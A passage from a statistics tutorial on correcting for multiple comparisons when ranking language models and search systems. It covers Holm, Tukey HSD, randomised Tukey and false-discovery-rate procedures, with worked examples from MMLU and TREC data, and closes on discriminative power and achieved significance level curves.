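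Some procedures gain further power from the logic of pairwise comparisons. If A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so not every combination of equal and unequal pairs is possible. Among five models, once one pair differs, at most six of the ten pairs can still be equal, as when four models tie and the fifth differs from them. Shaffer's procedure therefore divides alpha by 6 at the second step, where Holm's divides it by 9. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure checks every possible pattern of ties. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, compared five classifiers on 30 datasets. Of the ten pairs, four differed significantly under Bonferroni, five under Holm, six under Shaffer and eight under Bergmann-Hommel. Bergmann-Hommel's computation grows quickly because the number of patterns rises from 51 for five models to 21,146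 for nine.

In the ten-pair example, Shaffer's procedure separates the same four pairs as Holm, since its threshold for the fifth p-value is also 0.0083.

### Tukey's HSD

Tukey's HSD ("honestly significant difference") is designed for comparing every pair of models. If all the models are equal, any gap that passes the threshold is a Type I error. The largest gap is always between the best and worst scores, so a threshold that this gap passes only 5% of the time keeps the chance of any Type I error at 5%.

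The test uses the studentised range:

q = (highest mean − lowest mean) / (s / √n)

Here s² is the variance that remains in the scores after removing the differences between models and between items, and n is the number of items. For five models with equal true mean scores and many items, q exceeds 3.86 with probability 0.05.

The standard error of a difference between two means is √2 times the denominator of q, so dividing the critical value of q by √2 puts it on the same scale as a t-value. For five models, the resulting threshold is 3.86/√2 = 2.73, slightly below Bonferroni's 2.81. Demšar's table gives the Tukey values for other numbers of models.

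| Models | Pairs | Tukey threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.73 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.16 | 3.26 |

Tukey's threshold is lower because it accounts for the overlap between pairs, while Bonferroni allows for the worst case. A t-value of 2.73 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0064, so Tukey's test separates the first four pairs in the example if all ten differences have about the same standard error. If that standard error is 1.99 points, as for the 62-to-38 pair, two models must be 5.4 points apart to be separated under Tukey and 5.6 under Bonferroni. Without a correction, 3.9 points is enough.

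The calculation assumes that the score difference has the same variance for every pair of models, which is doubtful for language models. Two versions of one model may differ on only a few items, so their score difference varies less than that of unrelated models. A single standard error for every pair is then too large for the related models and too small for some of the others.

Analysts often run an analysis of variance (ANOVA) before Tukey's test. ANOVA tests whether all the models are equal and produces one p-value for the whole set. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, it gave a false positive 5.2% of the time. A significant ANOVA doesn't identify which pairs differ, and the pairwise tests that follow still need correction. For example, if one model is much worse than four equal ones, ANOVA will almost always be significant, but uncorrected tests will still give too many false positives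 among the four equal models.

### The randomised Tukey HSD

A computer can find the distribution of the largest gap by shuffling the real scores, without a table or an assumption that they are normally distributed. Sakai (2013), in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, used this version to measure discriminative power, following Carterette (2012), in *Multiple testing in statistical analysis of systems-based information retrieval experiments*. It extends the permutation test from two models to any number:

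1. Take the score matrix and compute the gap between the mean scores of every pair of models.
2. Within each item's row, shuffle the scores at random among the models.
3. Compute the column means of the shuffled matrix, and record the highest mean minus the lowest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, starting from the original matrix.
5. For each pair, take as the p-value the share of the B recorded gaps that are at least as large as the pair's observed gap.

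Shuffling scores within a row preserves the difficulty of each item. The test compares each pair's observed gap with the largest gap between any two columns in the shuffled matrix, rather than only the gap between the same two columns, which corrects for multiple comparisons. The p-values can therefore be compared with 0.05 without further adjustment.

The null hypothesis is that all the models are interchangeable, so the result for one pair depends on the other models in the matrix. Including a very bad model adds low scores to every row. The shuffled means then vary more, so the gap between two good models must be larger to be significant.

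Sakai compared the randomised Tukey HSD test with uncorrected bootstrap tests on 20 search systems, which form 190 pairs, using 24 items. With intent recall, which measures how many of a query's possible meanings the results cover, the bootstrap tests found significant differences in 100 pairs (52.6%) and the Tukey test in 51 (26.8%). With D-Q, a metric that also considers how relevant each result is, the share fell proportionally further, from 36.8% to 6.3%.

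To choose the number of shuffles, B, Sakai plotted the p-values of all 190 pairs for several values of B. The results for 5,000 and 10,000 shuffles were almost identical, so he used 5,000. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) used 100,000.

### The false discovery rate

Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% means that 95% of experiments should contain no false positives. That is a strict standard for a leaderboard with hundreds of pairs, where one mistake among 80 significant differences may do little harm. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed instead limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If nothing is significant, the share counts as zero.

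When all the models are equal, every significant result is an error. The share of significant results that are errors is then 1 if there are any significant results and 0 if there are none, so its average, the false discovery rate, equals the family-wise error rate. When some models differ, correct results reduce this share, and the false discovery rate is lower than the family-wise error rate.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has three steps:

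1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest j for which the jth p-value is at or below jα/m.
3. Declare the first j pairs significant.

The threshold comes from estimating the share of false positives among the accepted pairs. If the analyst accepts every pair with a p-value up to p, at most about mp of them will be false positives. If j pairs pass, the estimated share is therefore mp/j. In the example, accepting the first seven pairs gives 10 × 0.027/7 = 3.9%, which is below 5%. Accepting eight gives 10 × 0.048/8 = 6.0%, which is too high.

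Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, and so is every smaller one, even if it is above its own threshold. Suppose two tests give p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, and the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. Both results are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg because 0.045 is below 0.05, but neither is significant under Holm, which stops at 0.040.

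Benjamini and Hochberg proved their original guarantee for independent tests. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that it also holds under a condition called positive regression dependency. They note that this covers comparisons of many treatments with a single control, and normal test statistics that are positively correlated. A comparison of all pairs doesn't fit that description, because differences such as A–B and B–C are negatively correlated. If B happens to do well, A's lead over B shrinks while B's lead over C grows. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the 5% limit for all pairs, although the procedure may still stay within it.

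Benjamini and Yekutieli's own procedure works under any form of dependence. It follows the same steps, but divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten pairs and 4.39 for 45. These are the thresholds in the example:

| Rank | p-value | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00500 | 0.005 | 0.00171 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.00556 | 0.010 | 0.00341 |
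| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.00625 | 0.015 | 0.00512 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.00714 | 0.020 | 0.00683 |
| 5 | 0.0085 | 0.00833 | 0.025 | 0.00854 |
| 6 | 0.0164 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.048 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Benjamini-Yekutieli separates five pairs, one more than Holm, but only because the p-value 0.0085 falls between the two methods' almost equal thresholds. It can also be stricter than Bonferroni. If the smallest of ten p-values were 0.003 and the rest were large, Bonferroni would separate that pair and Benjamini-Yekutieli would not. This helps explain why Benjamini-Yekutieli produced false positives less often than Bonferroni and Holm when Otero and colleagues simulated equal search systems. The result surprised them because limiting the false discovery rate is supposed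 to be the less strict aim.

### Six models on MMLU-Pro

The six-model comparison mentioned earlier, in which correction reduced the significant pairs from five of 15 to three, used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Mandujano Reyes chose open models of roughly seven billion parameters, whose accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Paired tests gave these p-values for the five pairs:

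| Pair | Gap (points) | p-value | After Bonferroni or Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | below 0.001 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | Not significant |
| Yi-6B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | Not significant |

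Whether the last two differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on which error rate the analyst wants to limit, so Mandujano Reyes's description of them as indistinguishable from noise is too strong as a general statement. Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the false discovery rate, would keep all five pairs, since its threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value is 5 × 0.05/15 = 0.017.

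The result for the third pair also depends on the statistical model used to estimate the standard error. Mandujano Reyes repeated the analysis with a mixed model, which treats the items as random draws and estimates the differences between all six models together. It uses one standard error, 1.30 points, for every pair, while the separate paired tests had standard errors from 1.13 points (for the two Yi models) to 1.40. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, the standard error rose from 1.27 to 1.30 points, and the p-value became 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

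This pair loses significance only under the Bonferroni correction. Holm's threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13 = 0.0038, so the pair would remain significant. It is also significant under Tukey's test, with an adjusted p-value of 0.040, although Tukey's correction is only approximate in a mixed model.

Earlier versions of the analysis made two mistakes that are easy to repeat. The first mixed model included a term for the subject of each question but not for the question itself, so it lost the benefit of pairing. Its standard error was 1.57 points, close to that of an unpaired test. The code also applied a Bonferroni correction to p-values that Tukey's method had already adjusted.

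### The floor on resampling p-values

A permutation test on few units can't produce a very small p-value, however large the difference between the models. With n units, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign signs to the differences. Even if every difference favours the same model, reversing all the signs gives a result equally far from zero, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. After a correction, this can be too large for any result to be significant.

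Hsieh and Lian (2026) ran into this problem in *Language Unalignability*, when they compared ways of training nine models to translate Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. They made 16 comparisons, each based on nine differences, one per model. With nine differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2/512 = 0.0039. Holm's first threshold is 0.05/16 = 0.0031, so the procedure must stop at the first step and no comparison can be significant. Equivalently, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 16 × 2/512 = 0.0625, which is above 0.05.

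Some of the differences were large and consistent. Under every condition, ordinary fine-tuning beat a method that trained only selected neurons, and it did so in at least eight of the nine models. Hsieh and Lian therefore reported the size of each difference, an interval around it and the number of models that showed it, instead of relying on significance. A tenth model would have made a significant result possible by lowering the floor, the smallest attainable p-value, to 2/1,024 = 0.0020. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction would also have made one possible if at least two of the 16 comparisons had reached the floor, because its second threshold is 0.0063.

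The same problem can arise on a benchmark with hundreds of items. When answers are scored right or wrong, only the items on which two models disagree affect the test. If two similar models disagree on eight of 500 items, the smallest possible p-value is 2/256 = 0.0078. Comparing all pairs of five models gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, so the test can't separate these two even if one wins all eight items. If the analyst flips the signs of whole clusters of items, the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of clusters.

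The number of random draws also limits how small a p-value can be, but this limit is easy to lower by adding draws. With 1,000 bootstrap draws, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. Bonferroni's threshold for 190 pairs is 0.00026, so a pair can pass only if none of the draws is as extreme as the observed gap. A count of zero is weak evidence that the true p-value is below the threshold, because a pair whose true p-value is 0.001 will give that count 37% of the time. Estimating such small p-values well takes tens of thousands of draws. The randomised Tukey HSD needs fewer, because it builds the correction into the recorded gaps and its threshold stays at 0.05.

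## Choosing the comparisons and the correction

Every correction depends on the number of comparisons, so the analyst has to decide which comparisons to include in the set, which statisticians call the family. The same p-value can be significant in a small family but not in a large one.

### Which pairs to test

With ten models, there are four usual choices. The last column assumes that every difference has a standard error of 2 points, about the same as for the 62-to-38 pair. Without a correction, a gap of 3.9 points would be significant.

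| Family | Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 0.0011 | 6.5 points |
| Neighbours in the ranking | 9 | 0.0056 | 5.5 points |
| Every model against the best | 9 | 0.0056 | 5.5 points |
| Every model against a baseline | 9 | 0.0056 | 5.5 points |

Comparing with a baseline suits a team that already uses one model and has nine possible replacements. The nine differences all share the baseline's scores, and Dunnett's test uses this overlap to lower the threshold for significance slightly, from 2.77 to 2.69 standard errors. This design doesn't compare the replacements with each other. If one has a p-value of 0.004 against the baseline and another has 0.02, only the first is significant, but that isn't evidence that the first is better than the second.

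Discriminative power is a share of all pairs, so it needs the full 45.

### Choosing the family after seeing the scores

The threshold of 0.0056 is guaranteed to work only if the analyst fixes the nine pairs in advance, because Bonferroni's proof adds up the error probabilities of a fixed list of tests. If the analyst uses the scores to choose the pairs, any of the 45 could end up on the list, and the proof then requires the threshold for 45.

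Comparing the best of ten models with the other nine shows how much this can matter. If "the best" means last year's winner, the nine pairs are fixed in advance. If it means whichever model scored highest this time, the pairs always include the largest gap between any two models, the one between first and last place. Even if all ten models were equally good and their scores varied equally, at least one of the nine tests would then come out significant about 15% of the time, three times the intended rate.

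Picking neighbours also uses all the pairs, because sorting ten scores orders all 45. But neighbours have the smallest gaps, so with ten equal models the threshold for nine tests would give far fewer false positives than intended. The better reason to correct for all 45 is that readers take a ranking as a claim about every pair. If A is above B and B is above C, they will also take A to be better than C.

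The *evalci* re-analysis mentioned earlier took this approach. It covered nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions, and *evalci* applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs while highlighting only the eight pairs of neighbours. Three of the eight gaps were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. (Only the overall accuracies were public, so the tests were unpaired, and a paired analysis might separate more of them.)

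The larger family made no difference here. The other 33 pairs passed easily, leaving three pairs, so the threshold for the next one was 0.05/3. In a family of eight, five would have passed, leaving the same three pairs and the same threshold. Under Bonferroni, the threshold would have been 0.0014 for 36 pairs and 0.0063 for eight. Holm's method therefore loses little power when all pairs are included, provided most of the differences are obvious.

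Another reason to include every pair is that the size of the family then doesn't depend on which systems score highest. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways to adapt language models to many languages, reports seven comparisons with a base model on each benchmark but corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems. Correcting for 28 comparisons instead of seven lowers the first threshold from 0.0071 to 0.0018.

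The analyst should declare the chosen family of comparisons before looking at the results. Lazic (2021) points out that scientists are free to choose the error rate, the tests to include and the method of correction, and that this freedom makes strong control of errors difficult. The ten p-values in the previous section gave from three to eight separated pairs, depending on the correction. An analyst who tries every correction and reports the most convenient one loses its guarantee on the error rate.

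Two analysts can also choose different families of comparisons for the same pair and both be right. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, distinguish the organisers of a shared evaluation, who compare every entry, from a team that compares only its own versions. One TREC evaluation had 110 entries, which gives 5,995 pairs and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000083. A team with five entries has ten pairs and a threshold of 0.005. A difference between two of the team's entries can therefore be significant in the team's paper but not in the organisers' overview, where the correction covers thousands of other comparisons.

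### Several metrics

An analyst who scores the same outputs with five metrics gets five p-values for every pair of models, or 225 for ten models. The analyst can correct these within each metric, as five families of 45, or across all metrics, as one family with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00022.

When measuring discriminative power, analysts should correct each metric's p-values separately. Otherwise, a metric's result would depend on which other metrics were in the study. The problem is clearest with Benjamini-Hochberg, because its threshold rises with the number of significant results. If one metric separates 40 of 45 pairs on its own and another separates 10, their thresholds are 0.044 and 0.011. If the analyst pools the 90 p-values and about 50 pass, both metrics get a threshold of about 0.028. The weaker metric can then gain pairs and the stronger one lose some, although no score has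 changed.

Correcting within each metric does not control the false positive rate for a claim that one model beats another on at least one of the five metrics. If each metric has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 25%. It would be 23% if the metrics were independent, and it is usually lower because metrics computed from the same outputs tend to agree. The risk is greatest when an author tries several metrics and reports only the one with the best result.

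Reporting every metric is a simple way to show whether a finding depends on the choice of metric. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested whether language models' answers resemble one another more than people's answers do. It corrected for multiple comparisons separately within each row of its results, for example across the languages tested, and reported the alternative metrics alongside the main one. Under each alternative, the gap for repeated answers from a single model was significant in every language except Basque, so the finding doesn't depend on the main metric alone.

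### The case for Wilcoxon with Benjamini-Hochberg

In the most detailed comparison of corrections for search evaluation, Otero and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon test with Benjamini-Hochberg and advise against the randomised Tukey HSD. They compared twelve procedures. Ten combined the t-test or the Wilcoxon test with one of five options: no correction, Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg or Benjamini-Yekutieli. The other two were ANOVA followed by Tukey's HSD, and the randomised Tukey HSD.

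They started from 129 real search systems that took part in TREC-8, each run on 50 items. For every system and item, they fitted a curve for the probability that the document at position p in the ranking is relevant:

h(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ₀ − θ₁p))

Drawing "relevant" or "not relevant" at each position with this probability gives an artificial ranking. The simulations created equally good systems by drawing 3, 5 or 10 rankings from the same curves, and different ones by changing θ₀ and θ₁ by a different proportion for each system. Each simulation was repeated 1,000 times for every original system, with 10, 30 or 50 items.

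When all the systems were equal, the uncorrected tests produced far too many false positives. The randomised Tukey HSD was the only procedure whose family-wise error rate stayed close to 5% throughout. Most of the other corrected procedures had rates well below 5%, especially those based on the t-test, although they came closer as the number of items grew. With 50 items, the rate for Wilcoxon with Benjamini-Hochberg was almost exactly 5%. ANOVA with Tukey's HSD is designed to control this error rate, but surprisingly, its rate was very high with 50 items and few systems.

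Otero and colleagues count an error rate below 5% as a fault, because a test that is stricter than intended loses power. When all the systems differed, the Wilcoxon test had the most power in every setting, both with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and without any correction. The randomised Tukey HSD test had almost no power with five or ten systems.

These results depend heavily on the definition of power. Otero's team measured complete power, the probability of separating every pair when every pair truly differs. Benjamini-Hochberg separates all m pairs exactly when the largest p-value is at or below mα/m = α, which is also when uncorrected tests separate them all. The two methods therefore always have the same complete power, so the finding that Benjamini-Hochberg loses no power follows from the definition.

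In the MMLU comparison, Holm separates 33 of the 36 pairs. Benjamini-Hochberg would separate all 36, because the reported accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 for the three closest pairs. Under complete power, Benjamini-Hochberg succeeds and Holm fails, just as Holm would if it had separated no pairs. Average power, the share of true differences that a procedure finds, would be 100% for Benjamini-Hochberg and 92% for Holm if all 36 pairs differ.

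The simulations also leave out the case where some systems are equal and others differ, which is usual in real comparisons and is where the two kinds of correction differ most. When all the systems are equal, the false discovery rate is the same as the family-wise error rate, so the same 5% limit applies to every procedure. False positives are impossible when all the systems differ, so a rule that declared every pair different without looking at the data would have perfect power.

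Suppose six of ten models are equally good and the other four differ from them and from each other. Then 15 pairs are equal and 30 are not. If a procedure has found all 30 real differences, Benjamini-Hochberg's threshold is at least 0.033, and the 15 equal pairs produce about 0.5 false positives on average. Holm's threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, which gives about 0.05 false positives. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore produces about ten times as many false positives here, and neither of Otero's simulations could have shown this.

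### Real data from the Million Query Track

Because simulated improvements might not resemble real ones, Otero's team also used the 2009 Million Query Track, a TREC evaluation with 35 systems and 687 judged items. They treated the average scores over all 687 items as the truth, and counted two systems as different if their averages were more than 0.05 percentage points apart. By this standard, 590 of the 595 pairs differed. They then drew 2,000 smaller sets of items at each size and recorded how many of the 590 differences each procedure found.

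This experiment used average power, which does not favour Benjamini-Hochberg in the same way. Benjamini-Hochberg again had the most power among the corrected tests, particularly with the Wilcoxon test. The randomised Tukey HSD did poorly and was the worst of all with more than 50 items.

Part of this ranking was also certain in advance, because Benjamini-Hochberg's thresholds are never lower than those of Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini-Yekutieli. With the same p-values, it always separates at least as many pairs as they do. The experiment could only show how large the advantage is and how these methods compare with Tukey's.

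The 0.05-point cut-off for a true difference is also very loose. If the per-item differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean over 687 items has a standard error of 0.38 points, more than seven times the cut-off. Some of the 590 pairs may therefore be equal or differ in the opposite direction. The experiment can't measure false positives, because only five pairs remain and there is no evidence that those five are equal.

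The randomised Tukey HSD is weak because it compares even the smallest observed gap with the largest gap in each shuffled matrix. Otero and colleagues' explanation is partly wrong. They suggest that because the test needs many shuffles, many of them will produce a gap larger than the observed one. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do so, so adding shuffles makes it more precise but doesn't make it larger.

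The advice to use the Wilcoxon test is the least safe to apply to language models. In Otero's simulation, equal systems share the same curves. This gives it the same built-in symmetry as Parapar's, so it can't reveal the errors that skewed scores cause on large benchmarks. Benjamini-Hochberg can't fix p-values that were too small to begin with. In *Inference at Scale*, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand advise against the Wilcoxon and sign tests for large search and recommendation experiments. On large benchmarks with graded scores, the t-test or permutation test is better to use with Benjamini-Hochberg.

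### Other evidence on the corrections

Boytsov, Belova and Westfall (2013) studied experiments that compare several systems with a baseline. They tested Holm's method on permutation p-values, along with two other permutation methods that control the family-wise error rate. In simulations based on TREC data, 66% to 92% of the individually significant results remained significant after correction. With 6,400 items, the corrected tests found at most 5% fewer true differences than the uncorrected ones, which produced many more false positives. The loss of power was more serious with 50 items, so a strict correction is likely to miss more true differences on a small search collection than on a benchmark with thousands of items.

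Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2024), in *Multiple Testing for IR and Recommendation System Experiments*, added recommendation data and corrections that control the false discovery rate. They favoured Benjamini-Yekutieli because it had the lowest Type I error rate and good average power when the differences varied in size. Otero's team considered this low error rate a drawback.

A low error rate isn't enough to justify a correction, because a test that never finds a difference has the lowest rate. The better argument for Benjamini-Yekutieli is that it controls the false discovery rate under any form of dependence between the tests. With 45 pairs, its threshold is less strict than Bonferroni's from the fifth-smallest p-value onwards, so it suits comparisons in which many pairs differ.

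In Otero's first simulation, the randomised Tukey HSD kept closer to the intended error rate than any other procedure, which gives some support to Sakai's preference for it. The disagreement is mostly about whether it matters more to limit the chance of even one false positive, as Sakai's test does, or to avoid missing real differences, which was the main aim of Otero's team.

Faggioli and Ferro (2021), in *System Effect Estimation by Sharding*, compared the Benjamini-Hochberg correction with Tukey's HSD on TREC-8 data. They split the documents at random into five parts, scored the 129 systems on each part, and fitted the same ANOVA model before applying either correction. Of the 8,256 system pairs, about 6,537 (79%) differed significantly under Benjamini-Hochberg and about 4,591 (56%) under Tukey's HSD. Every pair that was significant under Tukey's HSD was also significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

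They then repeated the random split to see which results changed. Under Tukey, 97.3% of the pairs that were not significant on one split were also not significant on another, compared with 92.4% under Benjamini-Hochberg. Faggioli and Ferro therefore recommend Tukey for stable results. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because Benjamini-Hochberg leaves fewer than half as many non-significant pairs. They imply that about 260 pairs changed under Benjamini-Hochberg and about 200 under Tukey, or 3.2% and 2.4% of all pairs. The experiment varied only the documents, so it doesn't show how the results would change with new items.

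### Whether an overall test must come first

Researchers disagree on whether an overall test that all the models are equal, such as ANOVA, must be significant before testing pairs of models. Mandujano Reyes runs pairwise tests only when the overall test is significant, citing Demšar's similar advice for comparing classifiers. A statistics note from the University of Geneva gives the same general rule, with an exception for comparisons planned in advance. It adds that many pairs that look significant after a non-significant ANOVA would no longer be significant after a correction, in which case the pairwise tests would not conflict with the ANOVA.

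Ferro and Sanderson call it incorrect to run Tukey's HSD only after a significant ANOVA, and cite textbooks by Jason Hsu and by Sakai. Tukey's threshold limits the family-wise error rate to 5% on its own. Requiring a significant ANOVA first can only remove significant results, so it lowers the test's power.

The two tests can disagree because ANOVA averages the variation over all the models, while Tukey's test compares the models in pairs. Suppose eight of ten models score 80%, one scores 83.25% and one 76.75%, and every difference has a standard error of 2 points. The best and worst models are 6.5 points apart, or 3.25 standard errors, which is above Tukey's threshold of 3.16. But the eight identical scores lower the average variation, and ANOVA gives a p-value of about 0.31. *Comparing multiple comparisons*, a guide to these tests, also warns that groups can differ without ANOVA detecting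 it.

ANOVA can also be significant when no pairwise test is. If five models score 81.9% and five score 78.1%, ANOVA gives a p-value of about 0.03, although no pair differs significantly even without a correction. This is good evidence that the ten models are not all equal, but it doesn't show which ones differ.

Requiring a significant ANOVA helps when the pairwise tests are uncorrected. With three models, it is enough to control the family-wise error rate. If all three are equal, ANOVA limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. If they are not all equal, at most one pair is equal, so at most one test can give a false positive. This argument fails with four or more models, as in the earlier example of one bad model and four equal ones.

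For discriminative power, Ferro and Sanderson have the better argument. The measure counts significantly different pairs, and Holm, Tukey and Benjamini-Hochberg can all identify these without an overall test. In the first example, one pair passes Tukey's threshold, but requiring a significant ANOVA first would set the count to zero.

### Matching the correction to the purpose

The family-wise error rate is the right one to control when even one false claim would be harmful, such as a developer's announcement that its model has overtaken a rival. Holm's method, applied to p-values from paired t-tests or permutation tests, is the safest default because it doesn't assume anything about how the tests are related or whether the differences have the same variance. Tukey's HSD can find significant differences between slightly more pairs if the variances are similar.

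A claim that one model beats all the others may need no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose a developer names one model in advance and will claim that it beats the nine others only if all nine p-values are at or below 0.05. If the claim is false, at least one rival is as good or better, and the test against that rival has at most a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the developer's model. The chance of making a false claim is therefore also at most 5%. If the developer instead uses the scores to choose the model, Holm's method over all 45 pairs is a cautious alternative.

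Benjamini-Hochberg is a better correction for screening than Bonferroni. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, which makes Bonferroni's threshold about 0.00001. If half the pairs turn out to be significant, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 0.025. Some of the significant pairs will be false positives, but that does little harm if the analyst uses the results to choose models for a second test on new items.

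The randomised Tukey HSD is useful more narrowly, for comparing metrics on a fixed set of models. Its low power matters less there because all metrics are subject to the same strict test, as long as enough pairs of models differ significantly to tell the metrics apart.

Some decisions need no correction. In *Bamboozled by Bonferroni*, the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson identifies conditions under which researchers should not adjust for multiple tests, and tentatively argues that the usual criteria for judging correction methods may not match what scientists and the public want. A company that has already narrowed its choice to two models has one comparison to make. If it picked those two before seeing these scores, the uncorrected p-value is the relevant one, because the other 44 pairs on the leaderboard don't affect its decision.

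## Computing discriminative power and drawing the achieved significance level curve

To compare two metrics, an analyst scores the same outputs with both, tests every pair of models under each metric, and counts the pairs that differ significantly at a chosen threshold. The achieved significance level (ASL) curve plots all of a metric's p-values in order, so it shows this count at every threshold.

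### From outputs to a curve

1. Run every model on the same items and keep the outputs.
2. Score those outputs with each metric. This gives one score matrix per metric, with the same rows and columns.
3. In each matrix, compute a p-value for every pair of models, using the same test throughout.
4. Sort each metric's p-values from smallest to largest.
5. Plot each p-value against its position in the order, with one line per metric.
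6. Draw a horizontal line at the significance threshold. The points on or below it are the separated pairs, and their share of all the pairs is the discriminative power.

If the models answered the items again for the second metric, randomness in their answers would add to the difference between the metrics. An item that one metric can't score has to be removed from both matrices for the same reason.

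A second horizontal line at the corrected threshold shows how many pairs remain significant after correction. *PolyRoute* (2026) reports the counts with and without correction for its leaderboard of 13 systems. Of the 78 pairs, 55 differ significantly at a threshold of 0.01 and 48 at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01/78, so discriminative power is 71% without correction and 62% with it.

Other corrections use thresholds that change with a p-value's position in the sorted order. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold rises in a straight line from α/m to α, while Holm's stays low for most of the plot and rises steeply at the end.

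A metric with a lower curve separates more pairs. Sakai describes the most discriminative metrics as those whose curves lie close to the origin, which applies when the pairs are sorted from the largest p-value to the smallest. When they are sorted from smallest to largest, as in the steps above, the better curve stays near the horizontal axis for longer. Most of the interesting p-values are tiny, so a logarithmic vertical axis shows them better than a linear one. Sakai's lecture instead magnifies the bottom of the plot by cutting the vertical axis off at 0.1. The plot's curves cover the 2,701 pairs formed by 74 entries to a 2005 search evaluation.

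The same procedure can compare things other than metrics. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (2025) keeps the metric fixed and varies the relevance judgements to test whether a cheaper set separates as many pairs as the original. It calls the share of separated pairs "sensitivity".

### Sakai's bootstrap method

The achieved significance level is the p-value, the smallest significance level at which the result would still be significant. The term comes from the statisticians Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani, who developed much of the theory of the bootstrap.

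Sakai's original method computes it for each pair of models as follows:

1. Take the difference between the two models' scores on each item, and divide the mean difference by its standard error to get t.
2. Subtract the mean from every difference. The centred differences average zero, as the null hypothesis requires.
3. Draw n of the centred differences with replacement, and compute t for the draw.
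4. Repeat step 3 B times. The ASL is the share of draws whose t is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Suppose the differences on five items are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. Their mean is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.1, so t = 2.0. The centred differences are 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.3 and −0.3. If a draw picks items 1, 3, 1, 2 and 4, its values are 0.1, 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, which give t = 1.2. Because 1.2 is closer to zero than 2.0, this draw doesn't add to the count.

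The simpler bootstrap described earlier compares mean differences, while Sakai's version compares t-values, each calculated by dividing the draw's mean by its own standard error. This accounts for some draws being more spread out than others, especially when there are few items.

The random draws add a little noise to the p-values. With 1,000 draws, an estimate of a true p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007. In a study with 105 pairs, several p-values may lie that close to the threshold, so a lead as small as the 80 significant pairs against 79 in Sakai's data could reverse with new draws. More draws reduce this noise, and a t-test avoids it.

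### The smallest significant gap

Sakai's method uses the same bootstrap tests, run on the full set of items, to estimate how large a gap between two models must be to be significant. Earlier stability methods split the items in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models the same way, so their results applied directly only to benchmarks half the size.

In Sakai's comparison of metrics on 50 Chinese-language search queries, most metrics needed a gap of 0.08 to 0.10 between two systems' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for significance at the 0.05 level. At the 0.01 level most needed 0.10 to 0.12, which is a large difference between search systems. Q-measure, a metric that allows for degrees of relevance, needed 0.10 at both levels. A stricter significance level must require a larger gap, so these estimates are coarse.

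With separate paired tests, the score gap needed for significance varies from pair to pair. Suppose two similar models disagree on 20 of 500 items and split them 15 to 5. Their scores differ by 2 points, and the difference is significant under the exact McNemar test (p = 0.04). Two less similar models that disagree on 100 of the items and split them 60 to 40 differ by 4 points, but p = 0.06. The smallest significant gap is therefore a poor guide to whether other pairs differ significantly.

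### What Discpower changed

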